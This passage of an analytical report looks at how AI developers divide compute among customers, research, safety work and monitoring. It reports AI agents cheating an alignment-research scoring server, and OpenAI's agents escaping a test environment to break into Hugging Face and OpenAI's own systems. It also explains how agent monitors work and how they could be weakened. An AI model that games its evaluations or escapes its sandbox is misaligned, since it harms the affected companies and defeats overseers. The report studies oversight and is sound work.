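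Neither estimate can settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, the ratio in OpenAI's leaked figures for 2024. They acknowledge that this could badly distort the second estimate. Because that estimate also controls for training compute, the fixed ratio leaves only variation in how many people the companies employed. The first estimate uses more real variation, but it ignores the possibility that larger models require larger experiments.

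The data also end before agents did much research. Human researchers don't become 100 times more numerous or suddenly think faster, so their history may be a poor guide to what agents can do. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) made a similar objection a few months earlier. Forethought, a research organization, was answering an argument by Epoch AI that relied on an estimate of σ = 0.7 for labor and capital in American manufacturing. With γ = 0.5 and the compute for experiments fixed, the ceiling on the speed of research depends on σ as follows:

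| σ | Fastest possible progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Forethought considers a ceiling below 10 implausible. It argues that with unlimited labor, researchers could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and learn more from small ones. More efficient algorithms would also let them run more experiments on the same chips. Forethought therefore puts σ between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, the ceiling would hardly matter until total labor was many thousands of times what people supply.

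The conclusion depends heavily on an untested judgment about how fast research could go. Forethought has better evidence against a value of σ near zero. The largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run fewer experiments at the scale of its largest training runs than it could ten years ago. Algorithms have kept improving anyway, so researchers must be learning a lot from smaller experiments or replacing large ones in some other way.

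People can also limit what agents achieve. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for research capacity when effective compute is unlimited but AI can do only a share α of the tasks:

Maximum capacity = L ÷ (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here L is human labor and σ, which must be below 1, measures how easily one research task replaces another. With σ = 0.5, AI that can do half the tasks raises capacity at most fourfold, and AI that can do 90% raises it at most a hundredfold. Near these limits, running more copies of the same model adds almost no capacity, so the developer should use its power to train a model that can do more of the tasks.

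*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares research agents to robots that pick the low-hanging apples. Once agents running a new model have made the improvements within their reach, another 100 MW of the same agents will find little more. The best time to give agents more power would therefore be just after a better model arrives.

### How strong is the feedback?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in staff or compute. A better algorithm makes models more capable, and more capable models help researchers find the next algorithm. They calculate the strength of this loop by multiplying three quantities: the return on research effort, the increase in effort from a more capable model, and the increase in capability from a better algorithm. Progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1.

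They take the return on research to be about 1. They measure capability on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and the data imply a factor of 6.5 for the effect of better algorithms. Acceleration then requires each additional point on the index to raise research effort by more than:

1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 15%

For progress to accelerate by itself, Claude Opus 4.8, which scores one point above Opus 4.7, would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did. Nobody has measured this gain directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. In early 2025, the measured benefit of a model 16 points below Opus 4.8 was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is less than the 15% needed.

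A loop below that threshold can still justify taking power from customers. It multiplies the eventual gain from extra research by 1 ÷ (1 − s), where s is the product of the three quantities. At 9% per point, s is about 0.59 and the multiplier is 2.4. Applied to the 100 MW that OpenAI could have moved:

| Gain in research effort per index point | Efficiency gain in the long run | Customers end up with the equivalent of |
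|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9% | 909 MW |
| 3% | 8.6% | 923 MW |
| 6.2% | 11.8% | 950 MW |
| 9% | 17.5% | 998 MW |

Moving power from customers to automated research would eventually give customers better service if each percentage point moved made research more than 6.2% more productive. At 9%, service would take about two and a half years to catch up with what customers would otherwise have had, assuming that 1% more research effort initially speeds up progress by 1%. That is a long wait, given that OpenAI replaced GPT-5 as its leading model after four months.

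The true figure was probably below 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gain, and faster engineers don't speed up experiments that are waiting for chips. If AI helped only with the third of research that is human labor, the gain per point would be about 3%, and customers would never recover what they lost. But 9% is an average over a year or more, and the effect has probably grown.

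The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of the yearly improvement in algorithms that go up to tenfold. With a tenfold improvement and the same growth in research effort, the required gain would fall from 15% to about 7%, and the estimated 9% would be enough for acceleration. With the 2.5-fold improvement found for pretraining at the largest scale, the required gain would rise to about 18%. Research effort has probably also grown faster, because OpenAI's internal coding agents used a rapidly growing share of its research compute in 2026. If algorithms haven't improved faster in response, the return on research is below 1.

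In a July note published by METR (2026), two of the economists called their calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a substantial acceleration. Davidson and Houlden, of Forethought, expect more. They estimate a 60% chance that, once AI can do all AI research, software alone will produce more than three years' worth of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it will produce more than ten years' worth. A developer that believes this and thinks full automation is near will value research far above any saving on serving customers.

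### When money can't buy power

If a developer can buy as much power as it wants, it usually shouldn't take any from customers. The $2.1 billion that 100 MW earns in a year pays for 150 MW at $14 million per megawatt. If each megawatt earns $50 million, as Anthropic's does, 100 MW pays for 330 to 500 MW. A developer that wants more power for research could serve customers this year and use the revenue to buy more research power next year. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel described Anthropic doing this, putting the profit from each additional dollar of inference into training.

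The main argument for favoring research is that this exchange doesn't work when power is scarce. New sites take years to build, and money can't always shorten the wait. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition ended at least 20 US data-center projects in the first three months of 2026. The developer may still find capacity at a premium. But at $50 million per megawatt, the upper estimate for Anthropic's lease from SpaceX, OpenAI's $2.1 billion would pay for only 42 MW, so OpenAI would get more research power by taking 100 MW from its customers.

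Waiting also makes a megawatt less valuable relative to the competition. If OpenAI's capacity kept tripling each year, it would have about 17 GW in two years. The 150 MW that it paid for today would be less than 1% of that, whereas 100 MW was more than 5% of its capacity at the end of 2025.

Cunningham and colleagues make the same point more formally with a model. An extended version adds a second loop, in which better AI models raise revenue, which pays for more compute, which leads to better AI models. This loop depends on the assumption that compute grows in proportion to revenue. If the supply of power is fixed, more revenue buys no more compute, and only the research loop remains.

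For a single company, however, the supply is rarely completely fixed. Others still use most of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's estimate, and a company with money can outbid them for it. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Revenue may not have paid for the difference, since Anthropic has also raised a great deal from investors.

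Anthropic's cash reserves support the case for giving power to research. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. Lack of money evidently isn't what limits its capacity this month, so another billion dollars from customers would do little for it immediately.

A developer with nothing to buy today still has to consider revenue if it has committed to large compute bills later. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives. The company's reserves would cover about 15 months of that. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), Reuters has reported that about 80% of the compute spending Anthropic planned in an earlier prospectus is non-cancellable or due regardless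 of use.

### What investors want

Cunningham and colleagues note that AI developers fund most of their spending with outside investment rather than income from customers. Investors reward revenue, but Sevilla and colleagues argue that even an unprofitable model can help a company raise money by demonstrating progress. If a company triples its sales every year, losing a tenth of its revenue would set it back by only about five weeks. Investors might accept that delay in exchange for a clearly better model, but they might be less patient if growth had already slowed, as Anthropic's did in the third quarter of 2026.

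High revenue per megawatt can lead a developer to give customers less power. A company that needs $20 billion a year to pay its bills must use about 950 MW to serve customers if each megawatt earns $21 million a year, but only 400 MW if each earns $50 million. At the higher figure, a company that mainly wants to maximize profit would serve more customers, while one that serves customers mainly to pay for research could stop at 400 MW. Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, close to $1 billion according to Hindustan Times, while most of its compute went to research and internal use. This fits a company that serves customers mainly to pay for research, but it would also fit one that couldn't switch capacity to customers quickly.

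Patel uses this logic to predict that customers' share of compute will fall. In remarks quoted by the newsletter The AI Corner, he asks whether a company that earns $60 million to $70 million per megawatt would keep 40% of its compute for customers and pay the profit out to shareholders, or use that compute to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The choice is less obvious than he suggests, because the company could also spend the profit on more power. His argument works only once the company can't buy more power for less than its customers pay.

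### Competition and the best model

A developer that neglects research may lose the revenue it was trying to protect. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI earned a gross profit of about $2 billion during the four months when GPT-5 was its leading model, but spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before its release. Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook GPT-5 within three months. When a model loses its lead so quickly, the 100 MW that serves it may not earn $2 billion next year, and the research that would produce its successor has value beyond its effect on efficiency.

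The same competition can also give a developer reason to keep power for customers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that compute matters most in determining which companies can stay at the frontier, and that clever methods probably can't make up for having ten times less of it. A company that gives up revenue now may be unable to afford as much compute as its rivals later. In an earlier episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel estimated that Anthropic needed another 4 GW for inference to grow its revenue as expected in 2026, even if its research capacity didn't grow.

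A developer can run copies of its best model for researchers and customers at the same time, but it could also keep the model for its own researchers. This would free the power that customers would have used and prevent rivals from training on the model's output, a practice called distillation. Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation can reduce the compute a trailing rival needs several-fold. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distill DeepSeek's R1 model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

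Taking power from customers leaves them with a weaker model, for which they will pay less. Epoch AI's estimates of prices and serving costs imply that GPT-5.5 earns about twice as much per megawatt as the open model Kimi K2.6. If OpenAI could offer only models that its customers can get from anyone, its annual revenue per 100 MW might fall by half, to about $1 billion. The fall would be smaller if its second-best model were still better than what rivals sold.

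In the AI 2027 scenario, withholding the best models makes sense because the company's agents have already surpassed human researchers. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that the research advantage from running more of the best models was perhaps noticeable but not decisive, though it expected this to change within a few years. Anthropic already treats the advantage as essential. In thezvi's reading of its prospectus, the core of its business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company claims it will otherwise lose to its rivals.

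### When each side wins

A developer that wants one more megawatt for research can buy it or take it from customers, and should choose whichever costs less. For OpenAI, taking it from customers costs about $17 million a year after Microsoft's share. At the usual price of $10 million to $15 million, OpenAI should buy. If the only capacity available soon costs $30 million, it should take the megawatt from customers, as long as the research is worth at least $17 million. Anthropic's customers pay so much per megawatt that it should accept almost any lease price before reducing their service, unless it can cut uses that earn far less than the average.

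| | Customers should keep the power if | Research should get it if |
|---|---|---|
| More power | The developer can buy it soon for less than customers pay | None is available, or it costs more than customers pay |
| The last customers served | They pay by the token and would leave | They pay little or nothing for additional use |
| Research agents | They have made the easy improvements and need more human help | A new model has opened up work that they can do |
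| Experiments | Researchers have enough compute to test their best ideas | Good ideas are waiting for chips |
| Finances | Large bills are due and investors are worried about growth | Reserves are large and investors will wait |
| Rivals | They can copy the results cheaply | They are close enough to take the customers |

These conditions can conflict, and they can change within months. When a large new site opens, power is briefly plentiful and the developer has less reason to cut service. When a better model is ready, the developer has more reason to withhold it from customers, because its agents can do more research with each megawatt, but also more reason to offer it, because customers will pay more to use it.

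## How much of the power goes to safety work?

Only one leading developer, Anthropic, seems to publish a current figure. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the compute that it used for AI research went to safety, according to Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. If research took the same two-thirds of Anthropic's compute that week as in the first half of the year, safety's share of the total was:

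6% × 66% ≈ 4%

That would be about 55 MW of the 1.4 GW that Anthropic had at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI don't appear to have published anything comparable.

Headcount is a poor guide to how much power safety work uses, because 25 researchers could use a few dozen chips or all the chips at a large site. Some outsiders still count people. For example, Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

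### What counts as safety?

Anthropic calls its 6% figure conservative. Soni reports that the company counted a job as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. Dean and Larsen propose a stricter rule, which would count any job that made models more capable as capability work, even if it also made them safer. The table applies both rules to the main kinds of safety work. Anthropic's column is partly inferred because the company describes its rule only briefly.

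| Work | Example | Anthropic's 6% | Dean and Larsen's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Finding ways to supervise a model that is more capable than its supervisor | Counts | Counts, unless it also makes models more capable |
| Safety testing | Checking a new model for deception or dangerous skills | Probably counts | Counts |
| Monitoring of customers' use | Small models that look for misuse | Probably doesn't count, since it isn't research | Separate category |
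| Training that also improves the product | Teaching a model not to flatter its users | Counts only if safety is the main benefit | Doesn't count |

The last row could be the largest. Customers prefer a model that follows instructions and doesn't invent facts, and both qualities also make it safer. A developer can therefore count much of its later training as safety work, or none of it, without changing how it uses its chips.

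Journalists who read the same announcement described the figure differently. Soni called it "safety work", while Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that between 6% and 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to safety monitoring. The 12% is the share for research that Anthropic classes as AI-driven. The difference in wording matters because the power needed for monitoring depends on how much the other models are doing, whereas a company can set its research budget freely.

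Compute is also an incomplete measure of safety work. According to Business Today, Anthropic cautions that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips. A single week may also be unrepresentative, because the same amount of safety work would be a smaller share of compute in a week with a large training run.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

The best-known promise about safety compute dates from July 5, 2023, when OpenAI announced Superalignment, a new team that would look for ways for people to control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. The summary at the top of the page mentions the 20% but not the four years.

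The phrase "secured to date" fixed the amount at the level of July 2023, so it would not grow with the company. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's capacity at the end of that year as 0.2 GW. OpenAI may also have counted capacity that it had ordered but not yet received, which would make the promise larger. On the simpler assumption that it had secured 200 MW, the possible readings differ widely:

| Reading of the pledge | Power for safety | Share of OpenAI's 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 |
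|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 capacity in each of four years | 40 MW | 2.1% |
| 5% a year for four years | 10 MW | 0.5% |
| 1% or 2% a year for three years, the rest in the fourth | 2–4 MW, then 28–34 MW | 0.1–0.2% |
| 20% of whatever OpenAI has at the time | 380 MW | 20% |

The Superalignment team didn't know which reading applied. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to six people familiar with the team's work. One listed the first three readings as possibilities that nobody had ruled out. All six said the team never received close to 20% of the compute secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity in between. Managers routinely rejected the team's requests, and Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

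In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company disbanded the team of about 25 people. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Kahn's other sources were anonymous, but their accounts agree with Leike's.

That August, OpenAI restated the pledge in broader terms. In a letter published by Senator Brian Schatz's office (2024), five US senators had asked whether the company still planned to honor the 20%. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that it would keep its promise over multiple years, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. Sam Altman then wrote that safety work throughout the company would get "at least 20% of the computing resources". In his post, which Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* reproduces, he presented this as what OpenAI had said the previous July.

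Altman's 2024 promise was not quite the same as OpenAI's 2023 promise. In 2023 OpenAI reserved the compute for aligning superintelligent systems, though not all of it for the Superalignment team, because it expected many teams to contribute. It described work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as separate and additional. Under the 2024 wording, ordinary product testing can count. Altman also left out "secured to date", so a reader could easily take the promise to cover a fifth of OpenAI's growing fleet, which is almost ten times as much power as the most generous literal reading implies.

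OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how much compute safety work has received since, or to have replaced the pledge with a new number. The pledge's four years end in July 2027. Under the third reading, OpenAI could still meet the literal promise with about 30 MW in the final year, less than 1% of the power its planned 2026 spending would buy.

### Nine agents and $18,000

In 2023, OpenAI thought safety researchers could use 20% of a large developer's power, because it planned to build an automated alignment researcher and then apply "vast amounts of compute". Anthropic has since tried a small version of that plan, and it needed very little compute.

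Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who will have to supervise AI systems smarter than they are. The Superalignment team published a paper on the same problem in December 2023, and Leike, now at Anthropic, also took part in the new study.

The measure of success was the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

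(student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the strong model's score when it is trained on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60% and the best possible score is 80%, a student that scores 64.6% has recovered 23% of the gap, and one that scores 79.4% has recovered 97%.

Two researchers spent seven days adjusting four known methods and recovered 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, or 800 hours in total. Each had its own workspace and a different suggested starting point, and they shared findings on a forum. They recovered 97%, for about $18,000 in tokens and training costs. If all of that money had bought compute at OpenAI's average price for 2025, about $14 million per megawatt per year, the experiment would have used:

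$18,000 ÷ $14 million × 8,760 hours ≈ 11 MWh, or 94 kW for five days

A developer with 1 GW would hardly notice the power used by the experiments in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, mainly because the models were small. Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion, so that each training run took less than two hours.

The comparison with people is less impressive than the two percentages suggest. The researchers adjusted existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit unlimited attempts to the scoring server. The agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and told the student to choose it, ignoring the teacher. Anthropic found and disqualified these entries. The best legitimate method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics problems it had not been developed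 for and 47% on programming, while the second-best method made programming results worse.

The result did not carry over to a production model. With Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system, a method from the experiment improved the score by half a point, which could be due to chance. Anthropic's summary calls this method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues call it one of the top-performing ideas, and their list of examples gives it 78%, not 97%. They tried only one idea and one simple way of reading the model's preferences, so the test is weak evidence that such methods fail at scale. It does show that methods that succeed on a small model still need to be tested on a large one.

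### Ten failures and a larger model

In August 2026 Anthropic published a broader study, in which Claude tried to correct ten kinds of alignment failure, such as deception, flattery and violations of privacy. Claude repeatedly searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model with it and tested the result. The aim was to raise the model's scores on public benchmarks without making it less capable. Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those Claude had practiced on.

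On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average, while the average proposal from six experienced researchers closed 20%. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. The study's 28 participants had at most eight hours each and couldn't test and improve their ideas, while Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run on deception. Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison.

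This time there was also a more encouraging test at production scale. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. It tried over 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That method used just over 2,000 training examples, which Anthropic says made it about 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure.

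If that holds up, safety training could eventually need much less power than it does now. But the benchmarks covered fairly narrow failures, and Anthropic didn't test whether the improvements persist through long reinforcement learning on other tasks. Its announcement also omits the compute needed to try 50 solutions on a frontier model, a figure that would be more useful here than the number of training examples.

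### How much could safety research use?

Wen and colleagues say that a shortage of researchers limits alignment research today, because they have far more promising ideas than people to pursue them. If so, extra power would have done little for safety until recently. Kahn's sources disagree, at least about OpenAI in 2023 and 2024, where they say a lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Both accounts may be true, since some ideas need a small model and others need a large one.

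Agents make safety research less dependent on human researchers, so a developer can expand it by giving it more power. At the April experiment's cost of $22.50 an hour, one agent and its training runs need about 14 kW, so 10,000 of them would use around 140 MW. The last thousand would probably add little. When Anthropic gave its nine agents no separate starting points, they soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. Someone also has to check the results. Wen and colleagues expect the main difficulty to move from having ideas to designing tests that agents can't cheat. In the August study, a second AI found cheating attempts in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts.

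Work at frontier scale could use far more power with far fewer people. Suppose a safety team wants to know whether removing certain material from the training data makes a large model less deceptive, and the only reliable way to find out is to train the model twice. Repeating a run the size of GPT-4.5, at the middle of the ranges given earlier, would need:

63,000 chips × 1.45 kW ≈ 91 MW for 122 days

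That one comparison would cost about $390 million, as much as almost 22,000 experiments like the one in April. Few safety questions need anything so expensive, because researchers can usually start from an existing model and change only the later training. OpenAI's 2023 plan included deliberately training misaligned models to check whether its methods would detect them, which a team can do with models of many sizes. Still, the April result is a reason to repeat at least some small experiments on large models, and a safety team with a few megawatts can't do that often.

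### Monitoring grows with the work it covers

A research team can finish an experiment, but monitoring never ends. Its power depends on three quantities:

Monitoring power = power of the watched models × relative cost of the monitor × share of text checked

Romeo Dean assumed for AI 2027 that monitoring takes 5% of the monitored models' power. A more recent sample report by Dean and Larsen implies that monitoring needs 19% as much power as serving customers, though neither figure is a measurement. In the report, classifiers that look for misuse take 4% of a company's compute and customers take 21%, including the 2% whose data the company later trains on.

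Monitoring AI agents takes power even when incidents are rare, as Anthropic's internal system shows. A monitor checks every action by the company's research and engineering agents before it takes effect. In August it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or some 21,000 out of a billion. A second system reviews the agents' work afterward. Business Today reports that this system flagged one or two transcripts in every thousand, and that about 50 serious cases a week reached human reviewers. Because the monitor has to read every decision to find the few harmful ones, its power use rises with the number of agents even if their behavior improves.

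Checking in stages keeps the cost down. Suppose that a small monitor reads everything for 2% of the watched model's power. It flags two transcripts in a thousand, and a full-size model then reviews each one at the same cost as the original work:

2% + 0.2% = 2.2%

If the full-size model reviewed everything, monitoring would need as much power as the work itself. A smaller monitor uses less, but it has to catch the problems that matter, which becomes harder as the models it watches become more capable. Monitors mostly read, which helps because models read text much faster than they write it.

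### Dividing 1 GW

How much power does safety take in total? The following example uses 1,000 MW of IT power and these assumptions:

- Customers get 340 MW, and research and internal use get 660 MW, as at Anthropic in the first half of 2026.
- Safety research and testing take 6% of the 660 MW. This excludes all monitoring.
- Research agents use 50 MW of the 660 MW, which is toward the upper end of the estimates given earlier.
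- Monitoring covers customers and agents, and needs either 5% or 19% of the power that they use.
- Training that serves safety and the product equally takes 10% of the 660 MW. This figure is invented.

Monitoring the work that customers and agents run on 390 MW would then take 20 MW or 74 MW. In this simplified example, the monitoring power comes out of the two large budgets, but the amount of work to be monitored stays the same.

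| What counts as safety | With cheap monitoring | With expensive monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research and testing only | 40 MW (4%) | 40 MW (4%) |
| The same, plus monitoring | 59 MW (6%) | 114 MW (11%) |
| The same, plus training with both purposes | 125 MW (13%) | 180 MW (18%) |

So the same developer could report any share from 4% to 18%. If it expanded its agents from 50 MW to 200 MW by taking power from other research, monitoring them would need another 8 to 29 MW. That extra monitoring would raise safety's reported share even if nobody did more alignment research.

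### Proposals for a minimum share

Several proposals would set a minimum well above the 6% that Anthropic reports. In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others called for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. In the example, a third of research compute is 220 MW. But the target applies to budgets rather than compute, so if salaries make up about a third of development costs, as one estimate cited earlier suggests, a company could in theory meet it by paying safety researchers and giving them no chips.

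ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that 25% of compute go to safety once models reach 205 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and more after that. The 25% comes from nuclear power stations, where the post puts safety at 20–30% or more of construction costs. The threshold comes from a comparison of damage. The post estimates that Chernobyl caused $700 billion of damage and the worst AI attack so far $3 billion to $6 billion, at a time when the strongest public model scored 169. It assumes that danger doubles every 5 points:

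(205 − 169) ÷ 5 = 7.2 doublings, or about 150 times the danger

$4.5 billion × 150 ≈ $675 billion

The author admits that this is heavily simplified. Nothing suggests that damage doubles on such a schedule, and a power station's safety spending goes on concrete and backup cooling, which are more like monitoring than research. The author's better argument is the political one that a moderate commitment with a clear trigger might win acceptance and set a precedent, even though the author thinks 25% would obviously not be enough at that level of capability.

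Other proposals limit capability research instead of setting a share for safety. In Dean and Larsen's example of a slowdown, capability research falls from 66% of compute to 20% and customers get 51%. If 7% stays idle, as in their example without a slowdown, 22% is left for monitoring and research that doesn't make models more capable. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, proposes minimum shares for both customers and safety research, and wants the safety research to be transparent.

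Most of these plans would give safety between 220 MW and 250 MW of the gigawatt, but how much of an increase that is depends on what counts as safety work. To reach 250 MW, the developer in the example would have to add 210 MW if only research and testing count, but 70 MW under the widest definition with power-intensive monitoring. A company facing a minimum share would therefore have an incentive to prefer the wide definition. Dean and Larsen's strict rule is meant to prevent this, and they would also have companies describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that they class as non-capability work. They think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the error could be larger than all the compute Anthropic now uses for safety research.

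Raising safety research from 40 MW to 220 MW would be expensive. If customers gave up the 180 MW, the developer would lose $3.8 billion a year at OpenAI's average revenue per megawatt and $9 billion at $50 million per megawatt. If capability research gave it up instead, its compute would fall from 620 MW to 440 MW. With compute making up two-thirds of the research budget, research effort would become:

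(440 ÷ 620)^(2/3) ≈ 0.80

So capability research would lose about a fifth of its effort. In return, Gan's model suggests that moving compute from customers to safety early might lower a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed to 51%, and a 25% chance to 14%. These reductions depend on assumptions about how well safety research works, which nobody has measured at this scale. Gan also finds that fixing a constant share before anyone knows how well the research will work loses little, unless the safety work also advances capability. That supports simple minimum shares and a strict definition of what counts toward them.

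### Does scarcity squeeze safety or protect it?

One prediction is that safety work loses power first because it won't bring in revenue soon. The Superalignment team's experience fits this. Its flex requests competed with other projects, and according to Kahn's sources, it lost the only person with enough influence to argue for its compute when Sutskever withdrew after the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Five of them said the problems grew worse at that point, while another said they had existed from the start. Scarcity alone doesn't explain the refusals, and OpenAI's leaders evidently valued other uses more. The company's total power tripled in 2024, so a fixed promise of 40 MW or less was becoming easier to keep every month.

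Google's long-term researchers also lost compute to projects closer to a product. Developers have an additional reason to underfund safety research, because much of the harm it prevents would fall on other people.

The opposite prediction is that developers protect safety work because launches and training depend on it. This is most convincing for monitoring. If no agent may act until a monitor has checked it, and monitors use 5% as much power as the agents they watch, then 1 MW of monitors keeps 20 MW of agents running. Cutting that megawatt would stop all 20 MW of agents, so a developer that keeps the rule should cut almost anything else first. Failures of control can be even more disruptive. Ghaffary notes that OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 after its models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

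A developer short of power can weaken its monitoring of AI agents without ending it, by using a smaller model or checking only a sample of their activity. Outsiders would find this hard to see, because the company could still truthfully say that it monitors its agents. A rule that protects monitoring would therefore have to require monitors and specify how much they must catch.

Scarcity probably affects some kinds of safety work more than others. Tests that a model must pass before release have a deadline and a powerful group waiting for the result. Training that also improves the product meets customer demand. Alignment research for future systems has no such deadline, and neither a powerful group nor customers are waiting for it. In May 2024, as OpenAI was closing the team that had worked on future systems, Altman and Greg Brockman answered Leike's criticism by stressing rigorous testing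 and a tight feedback loop. Kahn read this as a shift toward testing models under development and away from theories about future ones.

Anthropic's 6% shows that some safety research continued while the company was turning customers away. It can't show whether the shortage reduced that research, because Anthropic has published no earlier figure. Anthropic plans to report such measurements regularly and expects them to change if developers agree to slow down. Regular figures would test the two predictions better than anything available now, provided they separated alignment research from monitoring. Otherwise, monitoring a growing number of agents could hide a cut in alignment research.

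## What happens to the power when a safety rule or pause stops one use?

The developer will usually find another use for the power. OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026. Within a week, other models had taken up GPUs equal to about 85% of what Astra lost. These seem to be the only figures any company has published on this. OpenAI and Anthropic have since paused or delayed training without saying where the capacity went.

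### One week in August

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On July 20, after discovering that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training. Containers are isolated environments in which a model can run code, and much reinforcement learning (RL) depends on them. OpenAI soon restored the service with tight restrictions. It also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. RL compute fell sharply while teams adapted their work, though OpenAI's account gives no percentage.

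On August 7 OpenAI announced, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. At that level, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. From then on, Astra could run only in research environments with higher security. In the following week, the number of GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. That rise offset about 85% of the fall, which makes it possible to work out how much Astra had before:

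17.2% × others = 85% × 59.2% × Astra, hence others ≈ 2.93 × Astra

Astra's share = 1 ÷ (1 + 2.93) ≈ 25%

For every 100 GPUs in the RL work that OpenAI analyzed, the change looked like this:

| | Before the new restrictions | The following week | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 | −15.1 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 | +12.8 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 | −2.3 |

If every GPU needed the same power, 100 MW of RL would have become 97.7 MW. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* accurately concludes that the compute "moved rather than stopped". This doesn't mean the restriction failed, because OpenAI wanted to keep Astra out of insecure environments, not to reduce its total research.

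### How far the figures can be trusted

OpenAI says the pattern is "consistent with substitution" and that researchers reported finding other uses for compute they could no longer use for Astra. But the figures cover one week at one company, with no control group to show what would have happened without the new rules.

Some of the 17.2% rise may have been a recovery that would have happened anyway, because RL on all models had fallen after July 20 and teams were still moving their work into the new environments in August. Astra's allocation may also have fallen for more than one reason. Most of its GPUs between July 20 and August 6 were running tests of the new safety and security measures, and some of those tests may have ended. If none had, the restrictions must have interrupted some of them, because everything else made up less than half of Astra's allocation and so could not account for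 a 59.2% cut. OpenAI did plan to move safety and alignment work into the secure environments first.

The data also cover only RL, so the missing 2.3 GPUs in every 100 may have served customers, run pretraining or stood idle. Allocation figures don't show how heavily the GPUs were used. OpenAI hasn't said what the other models were doing with their extra GPUs, so some of the work that replaced Astra's may have been safety research.

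The July shutdown had a different effect from the August restrictions. It affected a service that many RL workloads shared, so researchers couldn't avoid it by switching to another model, and total RL compute fell. The August rules applied to one class of models and left the others available. The breadth of a restriction seems to matter at least as much as its strictness, although the company may have used the chips that RL lost in July for other work.

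New safeguards use some capacity themselves. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its expanded monitoring takes roughly 20% of the inference compute that it monitors. With a fixed 100 MW for inference and its monitors, that leaves:

100 MW ÷ 1.2 ≈ 83 MW for the work and 17 MW for the monitors

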